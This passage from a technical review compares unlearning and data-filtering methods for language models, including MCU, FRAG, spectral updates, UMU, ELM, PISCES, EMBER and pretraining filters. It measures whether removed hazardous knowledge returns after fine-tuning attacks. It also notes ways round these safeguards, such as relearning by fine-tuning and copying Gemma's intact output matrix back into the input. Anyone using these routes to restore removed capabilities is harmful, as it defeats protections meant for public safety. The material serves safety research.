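where σ_k² is the variance of the activations along the component, T the number of fine-tuning steps and a a constant. If a · σ_k² is 0.1 for a dominant component, 20 steps undo 86% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of that variance, 20 steps undo 2%, and reaching 86% takes 2,000. On this account, changes to minor components last longer but not for ever. Xiao and colleagues add that minor components mostly carry details peculiar to one text, so training on other texts gives no consistent push along them. Both arguments treat the network as approximately linear, which holds only for modest changes to the weights.

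Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant part of each activation before computing the unlearning loss. RMU's forget loss, for instance, becomes

average of ‖P(h) − c · u‖²

where P removes whatever lies along the average activation or the leading principal components. They also added MCU to MLP Breaking, a method that trains the outputs of the feed-forward layers to stop pointing in their original direction. Some runs included CIR, an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang that removes dominant components from each weight update instead of from the loss.

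The experimenters used Deeb and Roger's test, fine-tuning on 80% of the questions and holding out the rest. The next table gives the percentage accuracy before and after this fine-tuning, and the range of MMLU scores across the three datasets.

| | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 | 58.7–61.8 |
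| With MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 | 60.3–61.5 |
| With CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 | 64.6–65.0 |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 | 63.8–64.7 |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. MCU lowers the final accuracy by 1 to 4 points on its own and by 3 to 9 points when added to CIR. The size of the rise in accuracy is misleading because the starting accuracies differ. With CIR alone, the cybersecurity score rises 17 points, but it starts below the 25% expected from guessing.

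Pairs that start at about the same accuracy allow a fairer comparison. In these pairs, MCU lowers final accuracy by three or four points when combined with CIR, but by less than one point without CIR. In biology, accuracy rises from 22.1% to 29.7% with CIR alone and from 22.8% to 26.4% with CIR and MCU. On Years, when RMU replaces MLP Breaking, it rises from 30.7% to 37.4% without MCU and from 31.7% to 33.7% with it. In cybersecurity, using RMU without CIR, it rises from 28.7% to 54.6% without MCU and from 28.8% to 53.9% with it.

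The best of these results is still remarkable, because the facts came from the model's original training and 26.4% is close to chance. MMLU fell by less than a point in that run. However, the method may partly defeat the test instead of removing the knowledge. MCU is designed to move the change into directions that differ from text to text, so the held-out facts could remain in the weights, each suppressed separately.

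There is fairly good evidence that the dominant components are the ones to avoid. Excluding random directions instead left the final biology accuracy at 29.7%, the same as without MCU. But excluding the leading components and not the average activation raised it to 35.4%, which is worse than not using MCU.

### How far the weights move, and which ones

Gradient ascent and task vectors barely change a model's weights, but moving the weights further does not necessarily remove more knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) linked resistance to relearning with the distance between the original and unlearned weights. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion weights, until it had moved about as far as their own unlearned model. Its WMDP cybersecurity score fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Judged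 by distance, the noisy model would seem resistant to relearning, even though it had forgotten almost nothing that fine-tuning could restore.

They argue that the location of the change matters more. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the gradient for the weight W_ij contains the factor x_j. When x_j is close to zero on the fine-tuning text, the weight hardly changes, so an edit to it survives. A developer should therefore edit weights whose inputs are active on the forget set and close to zero on other text. The edit is less likely to survive if the attacker fine-tunes on the forgotten material, which activates those inputs again.

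The forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG) turns this argument into a score. Let f_j and r_j be the typical size of input j on forget-set and retain-set text. Each weight gets two measures of importance,

F_ij = |W_ij| · f_j / r_j and R_ij = |W_ij| · r_j / f_j

and if D holds the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

The score is high when the changes fall on weights that matter more to the forget set. Random noise raises both cosines about equally, so the difference stays near zero.

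Chen and colleagues report that FRAG predicts relearning on TOFU far better than distance does. Excluding their own pruning method, they give rank correlations of −0.85 and −0.71 for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights, compared with −0.36 and +0.13 for distance (negative is better). Recalculating the correlations from the scores they list for individual models yields the same figures for distance, but only −0.3 to −0.4 for FRAG at either size. FRAG is then no clear improvement over distance for the smaller model. They acknowledge that FRAG separates pruning from ordinary unlearning much better than it ranks ordinary methods.

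Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP) applies the same idea to unlearning. It scores each weight in the feed-forward matrices higher for importance to the forget set and for size, and lower for importance to the retain set. It then sets the top-scoring 3% of weights in each row to zero. The experimenters then fine-tuned the smaller Llama model on the forget and retain sets together and measured extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer that the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly.

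| Epochs of fine-tuning | Retrained without the forget set | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

The forgotten knowledge eventually returns with every method. The fine-tuning data contained the forgotten facts, so even the retrained model learned some of them, reaching 0.365 after ten epochs. The FRP model reached twice that, but its score on retained knowledge and general tasks stayed below the retrained model's, so it wasn't simply better at learning in general. Some trace of the forgotten facts probably survived the pruning.

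FRP slows recovery but substantially lowers utility. Before fine-tuning, its utility score was 0.405, compared with 0.593 for the retrained model and 0.568 for NPO, which recovered only slightly faster than FRP. FRP's advantage over RMU is much clearer. Among models of about equal utility, extraction strength rose 1.9 to 4.9 times as much after RMU as after FRP.

TOFU's facts come from fine-tuning, so Chen and colleagues used WMDP's cybersecurity questions to test knowledge from original training. On Qwen2.5, FRP lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on retain-set text left it at 41.7%. After RMU, the same fine-tuning brought accuracy back up from 47.9% to 55.2%. FRP's edit lasted, but it had left accuracy well above chance even before the fine-tuning, and it reduced MMLU from 78.8% to 66.8%, whereas RMU reduced MMLU by less than a point.

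Resistance to relearning also depends heavily on the attack. When the larger Llama model had to forget 10% of TOFU's authors, its extraction strength after RMU rose by 0.024 with fine-tuning on the retain set, by 0.041 with fine-tuning on the forget set, and by 0.776 with fine-tuning on both together. On the smaller model, one epoch of fine-tuning after RMU raised extraction strength from 0.035 to 0.047 at one learning rate and to 0.461 at twice that rate, so a tester who tried only the lower rate would have reported that the knowledge was gone.

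### Updating a weight matrix as a whole

AdamW, the usual training algorithm, scales the change to each weight separately. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, keep the existing unlearning losses and change this step. Take the gradient

G = [[3, 1], [1, 3]]

Without its running averages, AdamW uses only the sign of each entry, which here gives a matrix of ones. G has strength 4 along the direction (1, 1) and strength 2 along (1, −1). The matrix of ones acts only along (1, 1), so the update loses the weaker direction.

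The spectral update keeps the directions and makes their strengths equal. If the singular value decomposition of the gradient is G = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, the step is

W ← W − η · UVᵀ

In the example, UVᵀ is the identity matrix, which acts equally along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Computing this decomposition at every step would be too slow for a large model, so the experimenters used optimisers that approximate it, of which SOAP worked best.

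To test relearning, they unlearned 10% of TOFU and then fine-tuned the model on a tenth of the forgotten data. Extraction strength ended lower after spectral updates than after AdamW with gradient difference, NPO and RMU. With NPO, it stayed close to a retrained model's level throughout. The test covered only these fine-tuned facts.

The results for general ability also cover knowledge from the model's original training. On Zephyr, gradient difference with AdamW lowered the WMDP biology score to 29.2% and MMLU from 58.8% to 45.3%. With spectral updates, biology fell to 27.9% and MMLU only to 50.8%. For RMU, changing the optimiser made little difference to either score.

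Choi and colleagues suggest that spectral updates slow relearning because they move forget-set activations further from their original values, so fine-tuning has more to undo. The work on minor components points to another possible reason. A weight gradient is a sum of terms that each contain an input activation, so its strongest directions tend to be those along which the activations vary most. A spectral update gives the weaker directions equal strength, so it may put more of the change in directions where fine-tuning is slow to reverse it.

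### Rehearsing the attack before release

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates a later fine-tuning attack while training the model, checks whether the forgotten answers return, and adjusts the weights to prevent that. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods. TAR simulates the attack with fine-tuning runs, and AntiDote uses weight changes generated by a separate network. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a related method that needs less computation, trains the model so that small changes to its weights do not undo the forgetting.

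A model might also resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything. TAR and AntiDote include an objective that protects useful abilities, but they evaluate it on the model before the simulated attack. A model that barely responded to any fine-tuning could therefore satisfy that objective, yet be of little use to people who download models to adapt them to their own work.

Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU) tries to block relearning without blocking other learning. It starts from a model θ₀ that has already gone through unlearning and trains an additional weight change E:

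1. Fine-tune a copy of θ₀ + E on the forgotten answers and record the resulting weight change Δ.
2. Add Δ to both θ₀ + E and θ₀.
3. Adjust E so that θ₀ + E + Δ still fails to give the forgotten answers, but matches θ₀ + Δ on the retain set.

The last step is novel because it compares the attacked model with θ₀ after applying Δ, not with θ₀ itself. Fine-tuning changes the model's predictions on retain-set text, and a loss that penalises any difference from θ₀ would train E to undo those changes, including useful ones. Applying Δ to both models makes these changes cancel. The developer repeats the steps, tests several saved versions on a small new task, and releases one that still learns well.

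The main tests used TOFU and FaithUn. FaithUn is a set of multiple-choice questions about real people the model learned about in its original training. The table covers a Llama model with 3 billion weights. For TOFU, the score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. The attack fine-tunes the model on a tenth of the forget set (at most four questions for TOFU) and tests it on the rest. The last column gives accuracy on news classification after separate fine-tuning on that task.

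| | TOFU, before → after attack | FaithUn, before → after attack | News classification (TOFU / FaithUn models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 19.3 → 45.4 | 0 → 48.1 | 82.0 / 80.9 |
| With UMU | 18.5 → 25.0 | 0 → 11.1 | 85.2 / 84.8 |
| RMU | 14.0 → 88.0 | 0 → 52.6 | 79.7 / 78.1 |
| With UMU | 13.7 → 52.3 | 0 → 15.8 | 84.0 / 83.2 |

UMU reduced recovery considerably and improved learning of the new task. Much of the improvement in learning came from the choice of reference. With θ₀ as the reference instead, gradient difference on TOFU recovered to 23.9, about the same as with UMU, but accuracy on news classification dropped to 78.9%. General ability mostly held up, but adding UMU to NPO on FaithUn lowered the Llama model's score on general benchmarks from 52.6 to 36.4.

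SAM did worse in the same study. Adding it to NPO increased recovery under this attack in all four combinations of model and dataset, such as from 8.5% to 11.7% with Llama on FaithUn. Xiao and colleagues also found its benefits inconsistent. Both groups were comparing SAM with their own methods, so neither was neutral, but their results agree.

UMU's figures come from its developers, and the attack in the table resembles the one UMU rehearses, since both fine-tune on forgotten answers. In a milder test that differs more from the rehearsal, using 1,000 ordinary instructions, UMU lowered recovery on FaithUn after unlearning with gradient difference from 33.3% to 9.9%. The rehearsals change only a small set of added weights, and Li and colleagues leave attacks on all the weights to future work.

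UMU's training objective also rewards firm suppression as much as removal. After RMU and UMU together, four questions about invented authors were still enough to raise the score on the others from 13.7 to 52.3. The zeros on FaithUn also suggest suppression, because a model that had lost the facts and was guessing would sometimes pick the correct option. A model that scores zero is either failing to answer in the expected form or avoiding an answer it can still identify.

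## Removing knowledge from the weights that store it

In the toy memory, deleting the terms that stored the forgotten answers left nothing for fine-tuning to bring back. Some researchers try to do the same in a language model, using what they know about its internals to find the weights that store knowledge of a subject and change only those. They often call this concept erasure, though they edit weights rather than activations, and their "concepts" are bodies of knowledge such as golf or Harry Potter.

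### Training a few early layers to predict like a novice

In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of the model's internals only to choose which layers to change. Their method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), borrows the contrast between a novice and an expert from Li and colleagues' CUT, but applies it to the model's predictions instead of its activations.

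The developer supplies forget-set texts, retain-set texts and two short introductions. One presents a text as the work of an expert in, say, bioweapons, and the other as the work of a novice. The original model then computes its next-token probabilities on each forget-set text three times, once without an introduction (P) and once with each of the two. The training target for a token is

P_target ∝ P · (P_novice / P_expert)^η

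By Bayes' rule, the ratio measures how much the token makes the text look like a novice's work rather than an expert's. The developer can therefore use the original model as the classifier instead of training a separate one.

Suppose only two tokens are possible and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 after the novice introduction, and 0.8 and 0.2 after the expert introduction. With η = 1, the target is 0.27 for the first token and 0.73 for the second. The experiments used η = 500, which puts nearly all the probability on the token with the highest ratio of novice to expert probability.

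Training fits the model to this target on the forget set and to its original predictions on the retain set. It changes only a low-rank adapter, a weight change that is the product of two thin matrices. In Zephyr, Gandikota and colleagues placed the adapter in layers 4 to 7, because earlier research had located factual knowledge in early and middle layers and their own trials worked best there. Restricting the rank also limits damage to the model's other abilities. With the restriction, the WMDP biology score fell to 29.7% and MMLU fell from 58.5% to 56.6%. Without it, the biology score fell further, to 25.4%, but MMLU fell to 45.2%.

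A model that had never read about a subject would still write ordinary sentences when asked about it, so the study treats RMU's gibberish as a defect. For smaller models, ELM adds a third loss to prevent gibberish. It follows each forget-set prompt with a sentence that proposes a change of topic. The original model continues from there using the target probabilities, and the new model trains on those continuations.

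The last column of the table gives the perplexity of each model's text about the forgotten subjects, as measured by another language model. Lower values mean more predictable text.

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, original | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| Zephyr, ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
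| Llama 3 8B Instruct, original | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |

ELM and RMU made Zephyr forget equally well, and ELM left its text more fluent. ELM made Llama forget much more than RMU did, but the resulting text scored worse. ELM also worked on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, where a version without the third loss lowered the biology score from 82.4% to 32.1%. On questions about Harry Potter, ELM lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 66.4% to 38.3%, compared with 58.6% for Eldan and Russinovich's model.

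Perplexity is a poor measure of whether text makes sense. When asked about the genomes of two virus families, the ELM version of Zephyr replied, "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant." Training a model to change the subject also teaches it to evade questions, which a model without knowledge of the subject would have no reason to do.

Linear probes on the ELM model did little better than chance at every layer. The length of its activations returned to normal by the middle layers, whereas RMU's stayed abnormal throughout. This makes it less likely that a large offset is masking the answers in the later layers, but the adapter could still prevent those layers from retrieving them. When the experimenters fine-tuned the model on the forget set itself, its biology score rose from 29.7% to 42.2% and its cybersecurity score from 27.2% to 29.4%. They conclude that relearning is possible but harder.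 The forget set may have taught the model some of the answers it gained, so the test doesn't show how many were still in the weights.

### Editing features in the feed-forward layers

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, chose the weights much more narrowly. Their method, PISCES, edits the feed-forward layers, whose output for a token is

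a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_n v_n

Each v_i is a fixed vector of weights, and each a_i is a number that the layer computes from its input. As in the toy memory, the input determines which terms are active, and the vectors contain the content. But a single v_i often contains information about several subjects, so deleting whole vectors would remove more than the intended knowledge.

PISCES separates the subjects with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Khoriaty and colleagues used to clamp features while a model runs. The autoencoder was trained on the layer's outputs, but since these are weighted sums of the v_i, it can also split the v_i themselves into features. The developer starts with the model, an autoencoder for each feed-forward layer and some text about the subject, then proceeds as follows:

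1. Collect words tied to the subject. For Greek culture, the researchers picked "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens", and software added variants such as "Athenian" and "Griechenland".
2. Find the features that promote or suppress these words, by multiplying each feature's vector by the matrix that turns activations into token scores. A person then discards features that are too broad, such as one for many nationalities, and software discards those whose removal lowers MMLU.
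3. Split every v_i into features and select the vectors in which a chosen feature is strong.
4. In those vectors, replace the feature's value with −μ times its highest value in any v_i of the layer. Rebuild the vectors and write them back into the model.

The output is an ordinary model with no extra software to switch off. Setting the feature to zero would have been enough to delete it, but PISCES makes it strongly negative. The search for good settings covered values of μ from 4 to 50. Suppose a vector contains a Greek feature at strength 3 and an architecture feature at strength 2, and the highest value of the Greek feature is 4. With μ = 10, the edit changes the 3 to −10 × 4 = −40 and leaves the 2 alone, so a vector that used to promote Greek words now strongly suppresses them.

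Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the method on 11 subjects, including baseball, gambling, uranium and Harry Potter. For each, the model answered 50 open questions about the subject and others about similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. To measure relearning, they adapted Deeb and Roger's test by fine-tuning the model on text about the subject, leaving out sentences that might answer a test question. The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's. MEMIT is an older method that rewrites many listed facts in one edit.

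| | Target subject | Similar topics | MMLU | Target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
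| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU looked almost the same before relearning. Afterwards, the RMU model recovered to 93% of its original accuracy and the PISCES model to 65%, so fine-tuning undoes the PISCES edit less easily. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning as well as PISCES did, but the MEMIT model had lost over 40% of its MMLU score, so general damage may have limited its recovery. ELM resisted relearning poorly, although its developers' own test found only modest recovery. The two tests used different models, subjects and fine-tuning text, and it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

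Even with PISCES, more than half of the original accuracy on Llama came back. Some of this may be new learning, since learning some facts about a subject can help with others. The study had no comparison model that had never learned about golf, so it could not test for this. Results also varied widely between subjects. On Gemma, accuracy on golf fell to 3.8% and returned to 76.9%, while accuracy on gambling fell to 10.0% and returned to only 26.6%, even though the autoencoder had found clear, well-matched features for both. Poorly matched features did predict weak forgetting. For uranium, the features stood for nuclear matters in general, and accuracy stayed at 36.8%.

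A later test suggests that much of the knowledge was accessible even without fine-tuning. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), two of whom also co-wrote the PISCES study, gave models the same questions in open and multiple-choice form. On eight subjects, Llama edited with PISCES answered 5.3% of the open questions correctly but 51.5% of the multiple-choice ones. The original Llama scored 74.5% and 86.2%, and a version edited with RMU scored 4.8% and 25.2%. Gemma edited with PISCES scored 6.5% and 60.5%.

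Suslik and colleagues describe PISCES as a method that suppresses generation, which fits how it works, since it selects features by the words they promote and then pushes against those words. After PISCES, Gemma gave the first name of Draco Malfoy's father as "Lionel" instead of "Lucius". A model edited this way may still be able to pick "Lucius" from a list. The relearning scores in the table came from open questions, so part of the advantage over RMU may reflect how hard it is to get the suppressed words back rather than how much knowledge the edit removed.

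### Editing token embeddings

Before the first layer runs, a language model replaces each token with a row of its embedding matrix. Suslik and colleagues argue that these rows already contain knowledge. The rows for names such as "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore" share a direction, so information about Harry Potter enters the model before any feed-forward layer has retrieved anything. If an unlearning method leaves these rows unchanged, fine-tuning could use them to recover the knowledge, and the method may have to edit later layers more aggressively to compensate.

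Their method, EMBER, takes 300 sentences about the subject and 300 unrelated ones, and collects the embeddings of all the tokens in them. It then approximates each embedding e_t as a sum of shared directions:

e_t = Y₁ₜ z₁ + Y₂ₜ z₂ + … + Y_kt z_k + ε_t

Here the z_i are the directions (100 for Gemma and 200 for Llama), Y_it is the amount of direction i in token t, and ε_t is the remaining error. For each direction, the algorithm keeps only the largest 1% of the amounts and sets the rest to zero, so that only a small group of tokens uses each direction. It alternates between solving for the directions and solving for the amounts until the fit stops improving.

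EMBER keeps a direction if its average amount is more than twice as large in tokens found only in the subject's sentences as in tokens found only in the unrelated ones. A language model then describes the direction's tokens without being told the subject, and in a separate step judges whether the description matches it. Finally, the edit subtracts the matching directions:

e_t ← e_t − δ · (sum of Y_it z_i over the matching directions)

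EMBER changes only a few rows of the model, at most 174 for any subject. Setting δ = 1 would subtract exactly the part that the factorisation found, but EMBER subtracts more, as PISCES does. Its effect kept growing until δ was about 50 or more. If "Hogwarts" contained 0.6 of a Harry Potter direction, δ = 50 would subtract 30 and leave it with −29.4.

The experiments covered 18 subjects and combined EMBER with methods that edit later layers. CRISP fine-tunes the model to suppress sparse-autoencoder features that are active on the subject. SNMF factorises feed-forward activations and removes the resulting directions from the feed-forward weights. The next table shows multiple-choice accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, where chance is 25%. These figures can't be compared with the PISCES relearning scores, which come from open-ended questions.

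| | Target subject | Similar topics | MMLU | Target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4% | 92.4% | 65.0% | – |
| RMU | 22.8% | 78.0% | 62.2% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 81.6% | 62.0% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76.6% | 59.3% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 79.2% | 60.4% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 76.4% | 60.4% | 35% |

The original model scored about 59 points above chance. After relearning, it scored 45 points above chance if it had been unlearned with RMU alone, 22 with RMU and EMBER, and 10 with SNMF and EMBER. EMBER helped less on Gemma, where it lowered the relearned score from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP.

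EMBER does not always reduce how much knowledge returns during relearning. In a repeat with five subjects and five random seeds, the score for SNMF on Llama rose by about nine points with or without EMBER, which only lowered the starting score. For RMU, EMBER halved the rise, from 45 points to 22.

EMBER may not work mainly by deleting knowledge. One of the study's controls replaced the rows EMBER edits with the average of all rows in the vocabulary, which erases whatever was particular to those tokens. This lowered Llama's accuracy on the target subjects only to 69.6%, whereas EMBER alone lowered it to 45.8%. EMBER can't have removed more from those rows than the control did, so the rest of its effect probably comes from the overshoot, which pushes the later layers away from the subject. Random noise scaled to the size of EMBER's edits left accuracy at 76.9%, so the direction of the push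 matters.

The side effects occur mostly with words that belong to the erased subject. After EMBER and SNMF removed Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry, but it asked for more context when asked who the main character in Harry Potter is. After the same treatment for Valentine's Day, Llama described the scent of a rose normally but got stuck in a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film.

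### Where knowledge can be read and where it is stored

All these methods depend on localisation, which means finding where a model stores a piece of knowledge. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether causal tracing, the best-known localisation technique, helps in choosing which layer to edit. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a question, such as a person's name, until the model no longer gives the correct answer. It then restores the original activations a few at a time. If restoring them at some layer recovers the answer, that layer seems a natural place to edit.

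The study measured how well edits at different layers changed the model's answers, then compared two statistical predictions of edit success, one based only on the choice of layer and the other also on the tracing results for each fact. Adding the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in edit success. The improvement was only about 3% even when the editing task copied the noise used in tracing. Spreading the edit over five layers didn't make the tracing results match edit success more closely.

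An edit can therefore succeed at a layer that tracing does not identify. A successful edit is weak evidence that the knowledge was stored there, since changing any step between the question and the answer may change the answer. The study concerned replacing answers, but the problem is worse for removal, which requires finding every copy of the old answer rather than just overriding it.

In a made-up example, feed-forward layers and attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) each add 3 points to the right answer's score, and the best wrong answer scores 4. The right answer wins 6 to 4, but deleting the feed-forward contribution lowers its score to 3, so the model gets the question wrong. If the same is true of every question on a subject, accuracy falls to zero while half of the stored signal remains. Fine-tuning that strengthens the attention heads' contribution by more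 than a third would then restore all the answers, including those missing from the fine-tuning text.

Some evidence suggests that real models store knowledge in several places. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research that also found knowledge in attention heads, which PISCES does not edit. The SNMF search found features for the same subject in many layers, and EMBER's success with RMU suggests that the embeddings help removed knowledge return. None of this work measures how many complete copies of a fact a model holds.

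Removing an interpretable feature can also have no effect. Suslik and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Llama's embeddings to compare them with EMBER's factorisation. For Harry Potter and for baseball, they found three or four features that clearly represented the subject, but removing them did not change the model's accuracy at any strength they tried.

Researchers who edit weights accept that their methods miss some of the knowledge, and argue that covering more of the model would fix this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the gap between PISCES and RMU after relearning as evidence that editing the weights that encode a subject works better than general fine-tuning, and they propose extending the method to attention heads. EMBER applies the same idea to embeddings. The low relearning score of SNMF with EMBER is the best evidence that covering more of the model helps, because the test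 used multiple choice and MMLU fell by less than five points. Neither study compared its edited models with one that had never learned the subject.

The reply also assumes that the developer can list the places that need editing and change them all without ruining the model. EMBER shows how hard that is. Gemma normally uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its final token scores. EMBER edits only the input side, because even small changes on the output side badly damaged the model's writing. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could therefore bypass the edit by copying the intact output matrix back into the input. They also edited only English tokens, so a question in another language could still reach the subject through unedited tokens.

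## Training so that the knowledge is absent from the start

A developer who keeps a subject out of training does not have to find the weights that store it. The resulting model is also the natural baseline for evaluating unlearning, because it shows how a model without the knowledge answers questions and how quickly it learns the subject from new text.

### Filtering out documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove hazardous biology. To build the filters, they used Llama 3.3 to list scientific terms from WMDP's hazardous papers that rarely appear in general text. Both filters kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. The strong filter discarded the rest, while the weak filter passed them to a small classifier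 and discarded only those that scored as hazardous. Building the filtering system and running it on all the training text added 0.83% to the compute used for training.

WMDP's biology questions are partly guessable, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore used two stricter versions. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other, the cloze version, measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options together. Random guessing would score 25% on both. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

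| Filter in main training / final stage | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong / strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Strong / weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Weak / weak | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The researchers stopped training the unfiltered model once it passed 50% on the ordinary WMDP questions, so it was no expert. Filtering lowered the cloze score to about chance, but lowered the multiple-choice score only about halfway to chance, which is 25%. The filter may have missed some text, or the models may have worked out some answers from general biology. Either way, 25% is probably too low a target for unlearning on multiple-choice questions. An unlearned model that scores 25% where a filtered one scores 35% may be avoiding answers that a model without the knowledge would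 get right.

O'Brien and colleagues tested relearning by fine-tuning the models on WMDP's hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The comparison models had learned the biology and then undergone circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that pushes activations on forget-set text to right angles with their original direction. They report that the filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. However, Wikipedia text had not restored the knowledge in Dang and colleagues' unlearned models.

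The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and the researchers concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect the shortage of good hazardous text to be the larger obstacle, since making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. They also used only one learning rate, and *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing a subject during pretraining, cites evidence that stronger fine-tuning settings can substantially reduce the resistance reported in earlier studies.

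### Filtering out single tokens

A harmless document can contain a hazardous sentence, and a model can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. They therefore filtered tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical content as a stand-in for hazardous content.

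To label the tokens, they picked out about 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder for a Gemma model. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and the label could spread to neighbouring tokens that activated one. The whole phrase "insert the catheter" should count, for example. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it on the training text. One version of the method, loss masking, keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but does not train the model to predict them. The other, removal, replaces them with a placeholder.

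Rathi and Radford measured how much training an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For their largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the full training compute with token removal and 1/30 with document filtering. The gap grew with model size. The filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable decline in performance outside biology and medicine.

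The relearning results are less one-sided. Rathi and Radford tuned the learning rate for each model and measured how much medical text it needed to match the unfiltered model. Models trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model, and those trained with loss masking needed three times as much, but those trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. This is far less than the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies differ in subject, model size, attack and comparison method, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards filtering too much. A document filter does not necessarily make a model hard to retrain.

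Their experiments also confirm that a topic probe can succeed on a model that knows hardly anything about the topic. Linear probes trained to tell medical tokens from others did almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one. A model can apparently recognise a subject by its unfamiliar words. But the probes did worse on the filtered models when they had to separate neurology from infectious disease.

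### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

Filters miss some hazardous documents, and strict filters also discard useful text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Their alternative keeps all the text and controls which weights it updates. It builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the idea of masking gradients so that selected data updates only a specific part of a network.

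Shilov and colleagues' version is called SGTM (selective gradient masking). Before training, the developer reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in each layer for the forget subject. Their weights are θ_forget, and the rest are θ_retain. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled as belonging to the forget subject, the whole network makes the prediction, but the software sets the gradient for θ_retain to zero, so only θ_forget learns.
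- On text labelled as safe, the software sets θ_forget to zero during the prediction, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
- On unlabelled text, training proceeds normally and can change every weight.

After training, the developer sets θ_forget to zero for good.

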